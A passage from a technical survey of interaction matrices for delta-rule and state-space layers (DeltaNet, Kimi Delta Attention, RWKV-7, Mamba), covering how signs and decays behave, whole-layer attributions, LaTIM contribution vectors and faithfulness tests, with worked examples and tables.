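The signs depend on the range of the write strengths, but the separation does not. When a write strength $\beta_t$ is above 1, old content along the key is multiplied by a negative factor, $1-\beta_t$. This factor is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix (*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, 2026). *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proved that negative eigenvalues let linear recurrent layers solve tracking problems they could not otherwise solve, such as parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

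The interaction matrix shows how a single head can compute the parity of a bit string. The first token writes the value 1 at a key $k$ with write strength $\beta=1$. After that, each 1 in the string writes the value 0 at the same key with $\beta=2$, and each 0 has $\beta=0$. For a query equal to $k$, the first token's weight is 1 after an even number of 1s and −1 after an odd number, so its column of the matrix records the parity at each position. The 1s in the string have larger weights, 2 or −2, but contribute nothing to the output because their values are 0, even though deleting any one of them would reverse the answer.

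With unit-length keys and queries, $|A_{tj}|\le\beta_j$ still holds, so a heatmap needs a range of −2 to 2. However, the limit on the sum of squared weights in a row no longer holds. For example, if all tokens have the same key, the query matches it, and every write strength is 2, then every weight in the row is 2 or −2 and the squares sum to $4t$.

### Several writes per token

Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, let each token write to the memory $n$ times in a row. Each write has its own key, value and write strength, all computed from the same token:

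$$S_{t,i}=S_{t,i-1}\,(I-\beta_{t,i}k_{t,i}k_{t,i}^\top)+\beta_{t,i}\,v_{t,i}k_{t,i}^\top,\qquad i=1,\dots,n .$$

The layer reads the memory only after the last write. If $H_{s,i}=I-\beta_{s,i}k_{s,i}k_{s,i}^\top$, then the weight of token $j$'s $i$-th value in output $t$ is

$$A_{t,(j,i)}=\beta_{j,i}\,k_{j,i}^\top\,(H_{j,i+1}\cdots H_{j,n})(H_{j+1,1}\cdots H_{j+1,n})\cdots(H_{t,1}\cdots H_{t,n})\,q_t .$$

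This is DeltaNet's formula for a sequence $n$ times as long, and the code computes the layer the same way. It puts all the writes in one sequence, applies the ordinary recurrence and keeps every $n$-th output. The interaction matrix therefore has $L$ rows and $nL$ columns.

The $n$ weights for a source token can't be merged into one, because they multiply different values. If a token's two weights are 1 and −1, they sum to zero, but the token contributes $v_{j,1}-v_{j,2}$, which can be large. A plot with one cell per token pair therefore needs a measure other than the sum of the weights, such as the length of the combined contribution $\sum_iA_{t,(j,i)}v_{j,i}$. A token's effect on its own output is also more complicated than in DeltaNet, because its later writes can erase part of its earlier ones.

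With two writes, a single token can also rotate the memory, because the product of two reflections is a rotation. In Siems and colleagues' tests, one layer with two writes per token learned to track the rearrangements of three objects, for which ordinary DeltaNet needed three layers. The gated version applies one scalar gate per token, before the first write. The decays between tokens $j$ and $t$ therefore still factor out, and the same mask entry $\Gamma_{tj}$ multiplies all $n$ of token $j$'s weights.

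### A separate decay for each key dimension

Kimi Delta Attention is where the separation fails. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced its finer gates to make better use of a limited memory. The layer replaces the number $\alpha_t$ with a diagonal matrix $D_t$ that has a decay for each key dimension:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}D_t\,(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top,$$

$$A_{tj}=\beta_j\,k_j^\top\,D_{j+1}(I-\beta_{j+1}k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top)\cdots D_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)\,q_t .$$

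The $D$ matrices cannot generally move to the front. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, give the exact condition. The gate and the correction commute only if

$$\beta\,k_ak_b\,(\alpha_a-\alpha_b)=0$$

for every pair of key dimensions $a$ and $b$. A scalar gate always satisfies this because all its decays are equal. With separate decays, a nonzero correction satisfies it only if the key is zero in one of any two dimensions that decay differently, which trained keys are unlikely to be.

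A two-token example rules out any mask at all. Let both tokens have the key $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and write at full strength, and let the query be $(0,1)$. In DeltaNet, the second token completely overwrites the first, whose weight is therefore zero. Any mask would leave it at zero. Now let the second token's gate keep the first key dimension intact and halve the second. The first token's weight becomes

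$$(0.6,\,0.8)\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.48\\0.36\end{pmatrix}=-0.144 .$$

The gate has moved the stored content from the address $(0.6,\,0.8)$ to $(0.6,\,0.4)$, so erasing at the original key no longer removes all of it. Halving the first dimension instead would give a weight of +0.144. The gates in Kimi Delta Attention can therefore give an overwritten token a nonzero weight and determine the sign of that weight, even though all the decays are positive.

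The product of a read matrix and a correction matrix survives, with the decay inside each dot product. Dborin derives the coefficients. Leaving out the constant query scale, they are

$$R_{ti}=k_i^\top D_{i+1}\cdots D_t\,q_t,\qquad G_{ti}=\beta_t\,k_i^\top D_{i+1}\cdots D_t\,k_t ,$$

and the interaction matrix is $A=R\,(I+G)^{-1}\operatorname{diag}(\beta)$. To compute these with ordinary matrix products, Hatamizadeh and colleagues multiply one side of each dot product by the cumulative decay and divide the other side by it. That works within a chunk, but over a whole document the division can overflow. With a decay of 0.9 in some dimension, the divided keys exceed the range of 32-bit floats in fewer than 1,000 tokens. The backward procedure for a single row avoids this, since it only has to multiply by $D_j$ where it previously multiplied by $\alpha_j$.

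A finer gate can improve the model as well as make it harder to analyse. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FG²-GDN*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter hybrids that differed only in their recurrent layers and tested them on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. At 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet averaged 61.6 and Kimi Delta Attention 61.5. At 8,000 tokens, Kimi Delta Attention led by 55.0 to 51.0. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of this gap could be chance.

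Complex KDA allows decays from −1 to 1 and write strengths up to 2, so one token can rotate the memory with a single write. For example, a gate of $(-1,\,1)$ and a write strength of 2 at the key $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ turn the query by 90 degrees. If every later token applied this transition, a value stored at $(1,0)$ and read with the query $(1,0)$ would have weights proportional to 0, −1, 0 and 1 over the next four tokens, and then the cycle would repeat. Siems and colleagues found that a version with 1.3 billion parameters was about as good at language modelling as ordinary Kimi Delta Attention. In separate tracking tests, widening the ranges of both the decays and the write strengths gave the best results on sequences longer than those in training.

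### RWKV-7

RWKV-7, from Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, also has a decay per key dimension, but it erases and writes at different addresses. Each token has a unit-length *removal key* $\hat\kappa_t$ and a *replacement key* $\tilde k_t$. In column-vector notation, with $\omega_t$ for the decays, $a_t$ for the erase strengths and $r_t$ for the query,

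$$S_t=S_{t-1}F_t+v_t\tilde k_t^\top,\qquad F_t=\operatorname{Diag}(\omega_t)-\hat\kappa_t\,(a_t\odot\hat\kappa_t)^\top,$$

$$A_{tj}=\tilde k_j^\top\,F_{j+1}\cdots F_t\,r_t .$$

There is no separate write strength in front because the replacement key already includes one. The model computes both keys from the same vector, but it multiplies the removal key by trained factors that range from about −5.3 to 9.4 across channels. Two tokens with identical replacement keys therefore do not necessarily overwrite each other, and a plot of overlaps between replacement keys would not show which tokens erase which.

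RWKV-7 also subtracts the recalled value as it was before the decay, whereas Kimi Delta Attention decays the state first. This matters even in the simplest case, where all dimensions have the same decay $\omega$ and the same erase strength $a$. The transition is then

$$F=\omega\Big(I-\frac{a}{\omega}\,\hat\kappa\hat\kappa^\top\Big).$$

The decay separates here, but the interaction term has an erase strength of $a/\omega$, not $a$. Since $\omega$ stays above about 0.55 and $a$ below 1, the ratio can reach about 1.8, and old content along the removal key can change sign. With $\omega=0.6$ and $a=0.9$, the layer multiplies that content by −0.3. Peng and colleagues allow only part of the negative range in their language models because they observed unstable training. When the gates differ between dimensions, as they normally do, the decay does not separate.

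RWKV-7 adds a bonus term that passes the current token's value directly to the output. The bonus depends only on the current token, so it would belong on the diagonal, but the matrix above omits it because the layer adds it after normalizing the memory's output.

### Separate erase and write gates

In all the delta-rule layers up to Kimi Delta Attention, $\beta_t$ controls both how much old content a token removes and how much new content it adds. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces it with an erase gate $b_t$, which has an entry per key dimension, and a write gate $w_t$, which has an entry per value dimension:

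$$S_t=S_{t-1}D_t\,\big(I-(b_t\odot k_t)\,k_t^\top\big)+(w_t\odot v_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

If every entry of both gates equals $\beta_t$, this is Kimi Delta Attention. The write gate scales the coordinates of a value differently, so a single weight per token pair is no longer enough. For value coordinate $c$,

$$A^{(c)}_{tj}=w_j[c]\;k_j^\top\,D_{j+1}\big(I-(b_{j+1}\odot k_{j+1})k_{j+1}^\top\big)\cdots D_t\big(I-(b_t\odot k_t)k_t^\top\big)\,q_t .$$

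Only the factor $w_j[c]$ depends on the coordinate, so the simplest approach is to treat $w_j\odot v_j$ as the value and keep one matrix per head. The weights then don't include how strongly each token writes, and a token whose write gate is almost closed can have a large weight but contribute very little.

Separate erase gates also remove the earlier limits on the size of the weights, which held because no transition could lengthen the query. Suppose the second token has the key $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and an erase gate of 1 in the first dimension and 0 in the second. Its transition turns the query $(0,1)$ into $(-0.48,\,1)$, which is longer. An earlier token with the key $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ had an overlap of 0.8 with the original query, but its weight is now 1.088, even without a negative eigenvalue or a decay above 1. *Complex KDA* (Siems et al.) notes that RWKV-7 also allows such transitions by default.

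FG²-GDN gets separate write strengths without this side effect. It multiplies both the key and the value by the square root of a per-dimension write strength, and uses the scaled key on both sides of the erasure. The scaled key is at most as long as the original, so the transition never lengthens the query. Each value coordinate still has a different factor, as in Gated DeltaNet-2.

A single program can compute rows for most of these layers. *ReWY* (2026), which speeds up the backward pass of delta-rule training, covers DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2 with one recurrence that has decay, erase and write gates. The backward procedure for a row generalizes in the same way. Start with $g=q_t$, and at each token, going backward, record the weight of the gated value and update $g$:

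$$k_j^\top g,\qquad g\leftarrow D_j\big(g-(b_j\odot k_j)\,(k_j^\top g)\big).$$

For the layers with a single write strength, multiplying the recorded weight by $\beta_j$ gives $A_{tj}$.

In the table, the layers have their usual nonnegative decays. "Set by the overlap" means that $k_j^\top q_t$ alone determines the sign of a weight.

| Layer | Matrices | Sign of a weight | Does decay separate? | Do keys in between matter? |
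|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | One per head | Set by the overlap | No decay | No |
| RetNet | One per head | Set by the overlap | Yes | No |
| Mamba | One per channel, each a sum of $N$ | Either; unequal decay can flip it | Only within each of the $N$ terms | No, only step sizes |
| Mamba-2 | One per head | Set by the overlap | Yes | No, only decays |
| DeltaNet | One per head | Either; corrections can flip it | No decay | Yes |
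| Gated DeltaNet | One per head | Same as DeltaNet's | Yes | Yes |
| Gated DeltaProduct | $n$ per head | Either; corrections can flip it | Yes | Yes, all $n$ per token |
| Kimi Delta Attention | One per head | Either; corrections and decay can flip it | No | Yes |
| RWKV-7 | One per head | Either; corrections and decay can flip it | Only if gates are equal across dimensions | Yes, the removal keys |
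| Gated DeltaNet-2 | One per head for gated values, one per value dimension for raw values | Either; corrections and decay can flip it | No | Yes, with their erase gates |

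## Adding convolutions, gates and normalization

The interaction matrix covers only the recurrence. In a trained layer, a convolution mixes several tokens into the value at each position before the recurrence, and the layer then normalizes and gates the recurrence's output. An attribution from tokens to the layer's output has to include these steps.

In Yang and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet, the layer first multiplies each token's vector by trained matrices to get raw queries, keys and values. A *short convolution* then replaces each raw vector with a weighted sum of itself and the few before it, usually four vectors in all, with separate weights for each channel. The layer applies the activation function $\text{SiLU}(p)=p\,\sigma(p)$ to each sum, where $\sigma(p)=1/(1+e^{-p})$ is the sigmoid. It then scales queries and keys to unit length, runs the recurrence and normalizes each head's output.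 An *output gate* multiplies each channel by a number that depends on the current token, and a last trained matrix, the *output projection*, combines the heads.

In a model with 400 million parameters, the convolution and output gate helped much more than the output normalization. Yang and colleagues removed each part separately and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 27.35 to 28.95 without the convolution and to 29.12 without the output gate, but only to 27.55 without the output normalization.

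### One matrix for a whole Mamba layer

Mamba also has a convolution, a SiLU and an output gate, and Ali and colleagues' matrices leave out all three. The same researchers added them later in 2024. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via A Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write the path from a channel's input to its output as a product of four matrices:

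$$y=Hx,\qquad H=W'\,\hat\alpha\,Z\,M .$$

Here $M$ is the convolution matrix, not the causal mask. Every row has the same filter weights, shifted one place from the row above. $Z$ is a diagonal matrix of the sigmoids from SiLU, $\hat\alpha$ is the recurrence's own matrix, and $W'$ is a diagonal matrix of output gate values.

SiLU and the gate are nonlinear, so no fixed matrix can reproduce them for every text. For a given text, however, each multiplies its input values by numbers that a program can record as the model runs. $H$ is therefore exact for that text, and it changes from text to text, as a softmax attention matrix does.

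Wolf and colleagues ignore biases and leave out the trained matrices at the start and end of the layer, because these matrices act on each token separately. But they do mix channels, so each $H$ describes one of the layer's inner channels, not a coordinate of the vectors that pass between layers.

The same approach works for other recurrent layers:

| Layer | Whole-layer matrix |
|---|---|
| Mamba | gate × recurrence × SiLU factors × convolution |
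| Mamba-2 | normalization × gate × recurrence × SiLU factors × convolution |
| Griffin | gate × recurrence × convolution |
| RWKV (an early version) | gate × recurrence |
| RetNet | gate and normalization × recurrence |

Griffin's recurrence keeps one number per channel, $h_t=a_th_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-a_t^2}\;i_tx_t$, where $a_t$ is a decay and $i_t$ an input gate. The weight of input $j$ in $h_t$ is $a_{j+1}\cdots a_t\sqrt{1-a_j^2}\;i_j$. Wolf and colleagues cover a version of RWKV from before that family adopted the delta rule. Its recurrence returns a weighted average, so before gating its weights are positive and sum to one, as in softmax attention. The formula for these weights leaves out RWKV's *token shift*, which mixes each value with the previous token's.

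For Mamba-2, the extra diagonal matrix contains one over the size of the head's output. The printed formula subtracts the mean before measuring that size, which RMS normalization does not do. It also lists one factor per head, but an $L\times L$ diagonal matrix needs one per token.

### Segmentation and perturbation tests

Wolf and colleagues tested these matrices mostly on images. A vision model treats patches of an image as tokens, so an attribution over tokens becomes a heatmap. They turned the heatmaps from a small vision Mamba model into outlines of the main object and compared these with the reference outlines in the ImageNet-Segmentation dataset. The main score, *mean intersection over union* (mIoU), is the area two regions share as a percentage of the area they cover together, averaged over classes.

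| Parts of the layer in the matrix | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.60 | 62.51 |
| All except SiLU | 79.32 | 62.41 |
| All except the gate | 75.11 | 55.78 |
| Recurrence only | 72.39 | 53.19 |
| All except the convolution | 70.01 | 50.64 |

Adding all the missing parts to the recurrence improved the score by more than nine points. But the version with a gate and no convolution scored worse than the recurrence alone, so adding only some of the parts can make a heatmap worse.

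Wolf and colleagues note that the convolution smooths the matrix, which probably gives it an advantage in this test. Objects in photographs are mostly connected regions, so a smoother heatmap may match their outlines better even if it doesn't describe the model better. A model could also recognize a boat partly from the water around it, and a heatmap that correctly showed this would score lower.

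Their perturbation tests measure more directly what the model uses. They ranked an image's pixels by attribution, masked between 10% and 90% of them, and computed the area under the model's accuracy curve. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first and slowly when the least relevant are masked first. The table shows ImageNet results for an attribution method that Ali and colleagues had adapted from transformers.

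| Attribution uses | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, recurrence only | 16.6 | 39.6 |
| Mamba, whole layer | 11.4 | 51.3 |
| Vision transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 |

The whole-layer matrices also did better than those from the recurrence alone when Wolf and colleagues used them directly or in rollout. The transformer's row is harder to interpret because it comes from a different model, whose accuracy may respond differently to masked pixels.

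The gains were smaller for text. Wolf and colleagues tested Mamba language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on questions from ARC-Easy, a science exam benchmark. The score on a test that adds words in order of relevance rose from about 0.92 to about 0.94 for both models. Another test removes the least relevant words first and measures the resulting error in the output. That error fell by 10% for one model and 13% for the other. In a further test on movie reviews, including the gate consistently helped.

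AMPLIFY is a method that uses explanations of a model's answers to write better prompts. Across six combinations of model and task, using whole-layer attributions in AMPLIFY gave an average accuracy 1.2 points higher than using attributions from the recurrence alone. The gain is useful, but a better prompt is only indirect evidence that an explanation is right.

Wolf and colleagues also found that the matrices look similar to those of transformers. They plotted absolute values and rescaled each matrix to a common range, so the plots don't show which weights are negative.

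### Contribution vectors

A separate matrix for every channel is hard to use. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers with at least 1,024 channels each, so it produces about 50,000 matrices for a single text. Averaging them, as Ali and colleagues did, ignores how large the values are.

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, keep vectors instead. Their method splits a layer's output $y_t$ into one *contribution vector* per source token,

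$$y_t=\sum_{j\le t}T_t(x_j),$$

where $T_t(x_j)$ is the part of the output that comes from token $j$'s input vector $x_j$. Researchers already did this for transformers. In a softmax head, the contribution is the attention weight times the token's value after the output projection. A token with a large weight but a tiny value therefore has a small contribution, which the weight alone would hide.

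To draw a heatmap, one still needs a number for each vector, and Pitorro and Treviso compare three choices. The simplest is the vector's length. ALTI, a method from work on transformers, instead measures how much closer the contribution brings us to the full output:

$$C_{tj}\;\propto\;\big[\lVert y_t\rVert_1-\lVert y_t-T_t(x_j)\rVert_1\big]_+ ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values, $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the scores in each row sum to one. ALTI-Logit takes the dot product between the contribution and the output direction of the predicted word, then combines the results across layers.

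The choice of score matters more for the delta rule than for softmax attention, because delta-rule contributions often cancel. In the three-token example with the query $(0,1)$ and full write strength, the contributions are −4.8, 16 and 0, and the output is 11.2. Scoring by length gives 4.8, 16 and 0. ALTI gives the second token the entire score, because the first token's contribution moves the output away from its final value. The vectors are worth keeping because neither score shows that the first token subtracted from the output.

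### The activation that does not split

The difficulty in Mamba is that SiLU comes after the convolution. The convolution adds up vectors from several tokens, and SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. If two tokens contribute 3 and −3 to one channel, SiLU of their sum is 0, but applying SiLU to each contribution gives 2.86 and −0.14, which add up to 2.72.

Pitorro and Treviso tried several approximations, including Taylor expansions around zero, and found that applying SiLU to each part separately had the lowest error in every layer. For a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the average difference from the true layer output was 0.21 in the first 16 layers, 0.45 in the middle 16 and 0.57 in the last 16. Outputs may be larger in later layers, which could account for some of the increase.

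They also trained a version with no error. They started from the released model and gradually replaced SiLU with a different activation, or with none, over about a billion tokens of further training. They then fine-tuned each version for German-to-English translation. The alignment error in the table measures how badly the attributions match the correct word pairs, and COMET is an automatic score for translation quality.

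| Activation | COMET | Alignment error | Difference from true output, by third of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 0.46 | 0, 0, 0 |
| SiLU, further training | 83.6 | 0.46 | 0.21, 0.43, 0.54 |
| SiLU | 83.4 | 0.47 | 0.21, 0.45, 0.57 |
| ReLU | 82.8 | 0.51 | 0.35, 0.83, 1.07 |

Removing SiLU reduced translation quality only slightly. It also did little to improve the attributions, since a model that kept SiLU had the same alignment error after the same amount of further training. Either the approximation is good enough or this test is too coarse to detect the difference.

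Wolf and colleagues split SiLU's output exactly, without retraining, by multiplying every part by the sigmoid of the whole sum. In the example, the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the parts become 1.5 and −1.5, which add up to the correct output, 0. Pitorro and Treviso likewise treat Mamba-2's normalization as a fixed linear map once the model has run, but they don't do this for SiLU. The drawback is that each token's part then depends on a sigmoid that the other tokens helped determine.

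### Copying, translation and retrieval

Copying is a convenient test because the right answer is known. Pitorro and Treviso trained eight-layer models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. In the layer where the copying happens, each copied token should draw on its original, so the heatmap should show a diagonal line. They measured AUC, the chance that a correct pair of tokens scores higher than an incorrect one.

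| Method | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence-only matrices | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | not available |

The large gain is in Mamba-2, and the convolution may explain part of it. A matrix for the recurrence alone attributes the output to the position whose value it used, but with a convolution over four tokens, the information in that value may come from a token up to three places earlier.

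This comparison has two problems. Pitorro and Treviso counted three neighbouring diagonals as correct because the models' heatmaps had shown patterns close to the diagonal rather than on it, so the reference answer depends partly on the methods being tested. They also did not test Wolf and colleagues' whole-layer matrices, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from using vectors and how much from including the convolution and gate.

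The translation tests used German–English sentences with human word alignments. An alignment error rate of 0 is a perfect match. Across four Mamba models, the recurrence-only matrices had error rates of 0.84 to 0.85, while LaTIM with vector length had 0.44 to 0.52. On a French–English dataset with automatic alignments, the error rate for the small Mamba-2 model fell from 0.69 to 0.35. Each result is for the best layer, and finding that layer requires the reference alignments, so someone explaining a new text would not know which layer to trust.

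The main alternative is MambaLRP, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced for Mamba-1 in 2024. It avoids choosing a layer by using *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes a relevance score backward from the model's output through every operation to the input tokens. On the German–English sentences, its error rates were 0.50 and 0.47 for the two Mamba-1 models, against 0.68 and 0.69 for ALTI-Logit, the LaTIM variant that combines layers. MambaLRP did better at explaining the model as a whole, although its AUC in the copying test was below the 0.5 expected by chance. It gives no token-to-token matrix for a single layer. Its closest equivalent for delta-rule models is DeltaTrace.

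LaTIM also helped explain a retrieval failure. Pitorro and Treviso gave Mamba-2 models a text with two named numbers and asked for one. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 81.7% of the time when the requested number came first and 43.6% when it came second. LaTIM's heatmaps consistently showed more weight on the first number. In a word-counting task, the first few occurrences of a repeated word also had much larger scores than later ones. A delta-rule head may behave differently, because a new write to the same key partly replaces the old one.

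Pitorro and Treviso write that LaTIM can be applied to DeltaNet, but their experiments, including those in the version published at ACL in July 2025, use only Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. They say that applying it to a new architecture requires a matrix for the part that mixes tokens and a way to handle the nonlinear parts around it. For delta-rule layers, that matrix is the interaction matrix.

### The formula for a Gated DeltaNet layer

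Let $p_j=W_vx_j$ be token $j$'s raw value in one head, before the convolution. The convolution has width $w$, and the vector $f_s$ contains each channel's weight for the token $s$ places back. The value that enters the recurrence at position $i$ is

$$v_i=z_i\odot\sum_{s=0}^{w-1}f_s\odot p_{i-s},$$

where $z_i$ is the sigmoid of that same sum. The recurrence then returns $o_t=\sum_{i\le t}A_{ti}v_i$. The layer divides this by its root mean square $\rho_t$, multiplies it by a trained scale $\lambda$ and by the output gate $m_t$, and applies the output projection $W_o$. Collecting everything that multiplies $p_j$ gives

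$$T_t(x_j)=\sum_{\text{heads}}W_o\Big[\frac{m_t\odot\lambda}{\rho_t}\odot\Big(\sum_{i=j}^{\min(t,\;j+w-1)}A_{ti}\;z_i\odot f_{i-j}\Big)\odot p_j\Big].$$

A convolution of width four lets a token affect an output through four columns of the interaction matrix: its own and those of the next three positions. The formula for Mamba in LaTIM's paper starts the sum over these columns one position too late, so it omits the token's own column.

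The same result for a single channel $c$ is a matrix like Wolf and colleagues':

$$H^{(c)}=\operatorname{diag}\!\Big(\frac{m_t[c]\,\lambda[c]}{\rho_t}\Big)\,A\,\operatorname{diag}(z_i[c])\,F_c ,$$

where the diagonals run over tokens and $F_c$ is the channel's convolution matrix. Mamba-2 measures the size of its output after the gate, while Gated DeltaNet measures it before. The diagonal factors for gate and normalization can be multiplied in either order, but $\rho_t$ has to come from the right place.

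A head with 128 value dimensions now has 128 matrices instead of one, because the convolution weights, sigmoids, scales and gates all differ between channels. At 4,096 tokens, the matrices take up 8.6 GB per head.

The three-token example shows why the difference matters. With $\beta=0.5$, no decay and the query $(1,0)$, the third row of $A$ is $[0.205,\;0.15,\;0.5]$. Suppose the head has two value channels. The convolution leaves the raw values unchanged in channel 1 and averages each raw value with the previous one in channel 2, with zero as the value before the first token. The example omits SiLU, the normalization and the output projection to keep the arithmetic short.

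| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in $A$ and in channel 1 | 0.205 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Weight in channel 2 | 0.1775 | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| Raw value | (4, 4) | (0, 10) | (2, 0) |
| Contribution, gate (1, 1) | (0.82, 0.71) | (0, 3.25) | (1, 0) |
| Contribution, gate (1, 0.1) | (0.82, 0.07) | (0, 0.33) | (1, 0) |

Token 2 has the smallest weight in the interaction matrix and token 3 the largest, but token 2 makes by far the largest contribution when the gate is open. Of that 3.25 contribution, 2.5 comes through position 3, because the convolution put half of token 2's raw value there. Averaging the two channels' weights would still rank token 3 first, at 0.375 against about 0.24 for token 2. Token 3 becomes the largest contributor when the gate nearly closes channel 2.

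With contribution vectors, a program doesn't have to store or average 128 matrices. To explain one output, it can compute one row of $A$ per head with the backward procedure and then sum at most four terms for each source token. In a layer with 2,048-dimensional outputs, the 4,096 contribution vectors take up about 34 MB. If only one direction of the output matters, such as the one for a predicted word, the program can multiply that direction by the transpose of $W_o$ once and then compute only a short dot product per head for each token.

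A simpler option, which gives one matrix per head, is to treat the value at each position after the convolution and SiLU as the source, rather than the token's raw input. $A$ alone then gives the weights, and the gate and normalization can be applied afterward with the output projection. The analysis stays exact, but each source may combine information from up to four tokens.

Other delta-rule layers with the same surrounding parts need only a different $A$. Adding up the contributions and comparing the total with the layer's output is a good test in every case. The total and the output should agree up to rounding if the memory started empty and the layer has no biases.

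### What the formula holds fixed

The contributions add up exactly because the formula fixes the queries, keys, write strengths, decay gates, SiLU sigmoids, normalization sizes and output gates at their values from the model's run. All of these depend on the tokens, so a token can affect the output in ways that its contribution does not include.

The keys are probably the most important omission. Through the convolution on the key path, a token also helps determine the keys of the tokens after it. Suppose a text contains "code: 7341" and the layer stores the number under a key built partly from the word "code". When a later question refers to the code, the layer retrieves the number through that key. The number may then have a large contribution and the word a small one, even though the layer could not have retrieved the number without the word.

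Holding the normalization fixed can also be misleading. If one token supplies a head's entire output, doubling its value after the convolution and SiLU doubles both $o_t$ and $\rho_t$, so the normalized output stays the same, whereas the formula with $\rho_t$ fixed predicts that it doubles. Normalization also removes most differences in output size between heads, so a head with small weights in $A$ can still be important.

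The output gate can change signs as well. Gated DeltaNet applies SiLU to the gate, which can make it as low as about −0.28, so a positive weight in $A$ can become a negative contribution in some channels. A heatmap of $A$ therefore shows whether the recurrence added or subtracted a value, but not the sign of that value's contribution after gating.

$x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$. In the first layer, it represents only the token at that position. In later layers, it also contains information that earlier layers moved there from other tokens, so a large contribution from position $j$ does not necessarily come from the token at position $j$.

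## Whether the matrix gives faithful attributions

A head's output at each token is the sum of the value vectors, weighted by that token's row of the interaction matrix. Many other sets of weights would give the same sum, so this alone does not make these weights a good explanation. A faithful attribution should also predict the effect of changing the text or the model's internal state. The interaction matrix gives the exact effect of changing a value. It needs a correction to give the effect of cancelling a token's update to the memory, and it captures only part of the effect of masking a word.

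### Changing a value and cancelling an update

The output is $o_t=\sum_j A_{tj}v_j$. If the keys, queries, write strengths and gates are held fixed, setting $v_j$ to zero subtracts exactly $A_{tj}v_j$ from the output, and replacing $v_j$ with $v'_j$ changes the output by $A_{tj}(v'_j-v_j)$.

A token with a value of zero still acts on the memory, because it erases what was stored at its key and puts nothing there. To cancel the whole update, we have to set $\beta_j=0$. In plain DeltaNet, the state after token $j$ is then $S_{j-1}$ instead of $S_{j-1}+\beta_je_jk_j^\top$. The difference between the two states passes through the transition matrices of the later tokens, which have not changed, and the query reads what is left:

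$$o_t-o_t^{(\beta_j=0)}=\beta_j\,e_j\,k_j^\top(I-\beta_{j+1}k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top)\cdots(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)\,q_t=A_{tj}\,e_j .$$

The removal effect of token $j$ is $A_{tj}e_j$, which uses the same weight but multiplies it by the write error instead of the value. It takes almost no extra computation. The backward procedure for a row already finds $k_j^\top g$ for each token, and multiplying this by the pseudo-value $u_j$ gives $A_{tj}e_j$.

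The two quantities can differ completely, as in the earlier example of two tokens that both write 10 at the same key with $\beta=1$. For a query equal to that key, the row is $[0,\,1]$. If we cancel either update alone, the output is still 10, because the other token's update stores the full 10. If we cancel both, the output is zero. Something similar could happen whenever a document states a fact twice.

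A token's contribution and the effect of removing it can also have opposite signs. In the three-token example with $\beta=1$ and the query $(1,0)$, the memory returns 18.4 before the third token's update. If the third value were 10 instead of 30, the token would contribute 10 to the output, yet cancelling its update would raise the output from 10 to 18.4. A token can also affect the output without contributing anything to it, like the 1s in the parity example. The write error of each 1 is minus the recalled value, and multiplying this error by the token's weight of 2 or −2 correctly predicts that the answer reverses.

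With a decay gate, the formula holds if we cancel the write but keep the token's decay. If we cancel the decay too, the older content also comes back at full strength:

$$o_t-o_t^{(\text{no }j)}=A_{tj}\,e_j-(1-\alpha_j)\,S_{j-1}\,g ,$$

where $g$ is what the tokens after $j$ have left of the query. A token at the end of a document might write almost nothing and still clear the memory with a gate near zero. Its weight would be tiny and its removal effect very large.

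### Removing tokens in a particular order

The contributions $A_{tj}v_j$ do match an unusual removal experiment, in which each token is removed after all earlier tokens have already been removed. The weights of tokens after $j$ do not depend on token $j$ or anything before it, so if the memory started empty at token $j+1$ instead of at token $j$, the output would lose exactly $A_{tj}v_j$.

Cancelling updates from last to first instead gives different numbers. Once every update after token $j$ is cancelled, no transition matrices remain between that token and the query, so cancelling token $j$'s update removes $R_{tj}u_j$, its pseudo-value times its entry in the read matrix. The table compares the three measures for the three-token example with $\beta=0.5$ and the query $(1,0)$.

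| Measure | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest removed first, $A_{tj}v_j$ | 2.05 | 3 | 15 | 20.05 |
| One token removed alone, $A_{tj}e_j$ | 2.05 | 2.55 | 9.95 | 14.55 |
| Newest removed first, $R_{tj}u_j$ | 5 | 5.1 | 9.95 | 20.05 |

All three measures rank the third token first, but its share of the output is about three quarters in the first row and half in the last. The effects of removing each token alone add up to less than the output because the tokens partly duplicate each other. For the two tokens that both wrote 10, the first measure gives $[0,\,10]$, the second gives $[0,\,0]$ and the third gives $[10,\,0]$.

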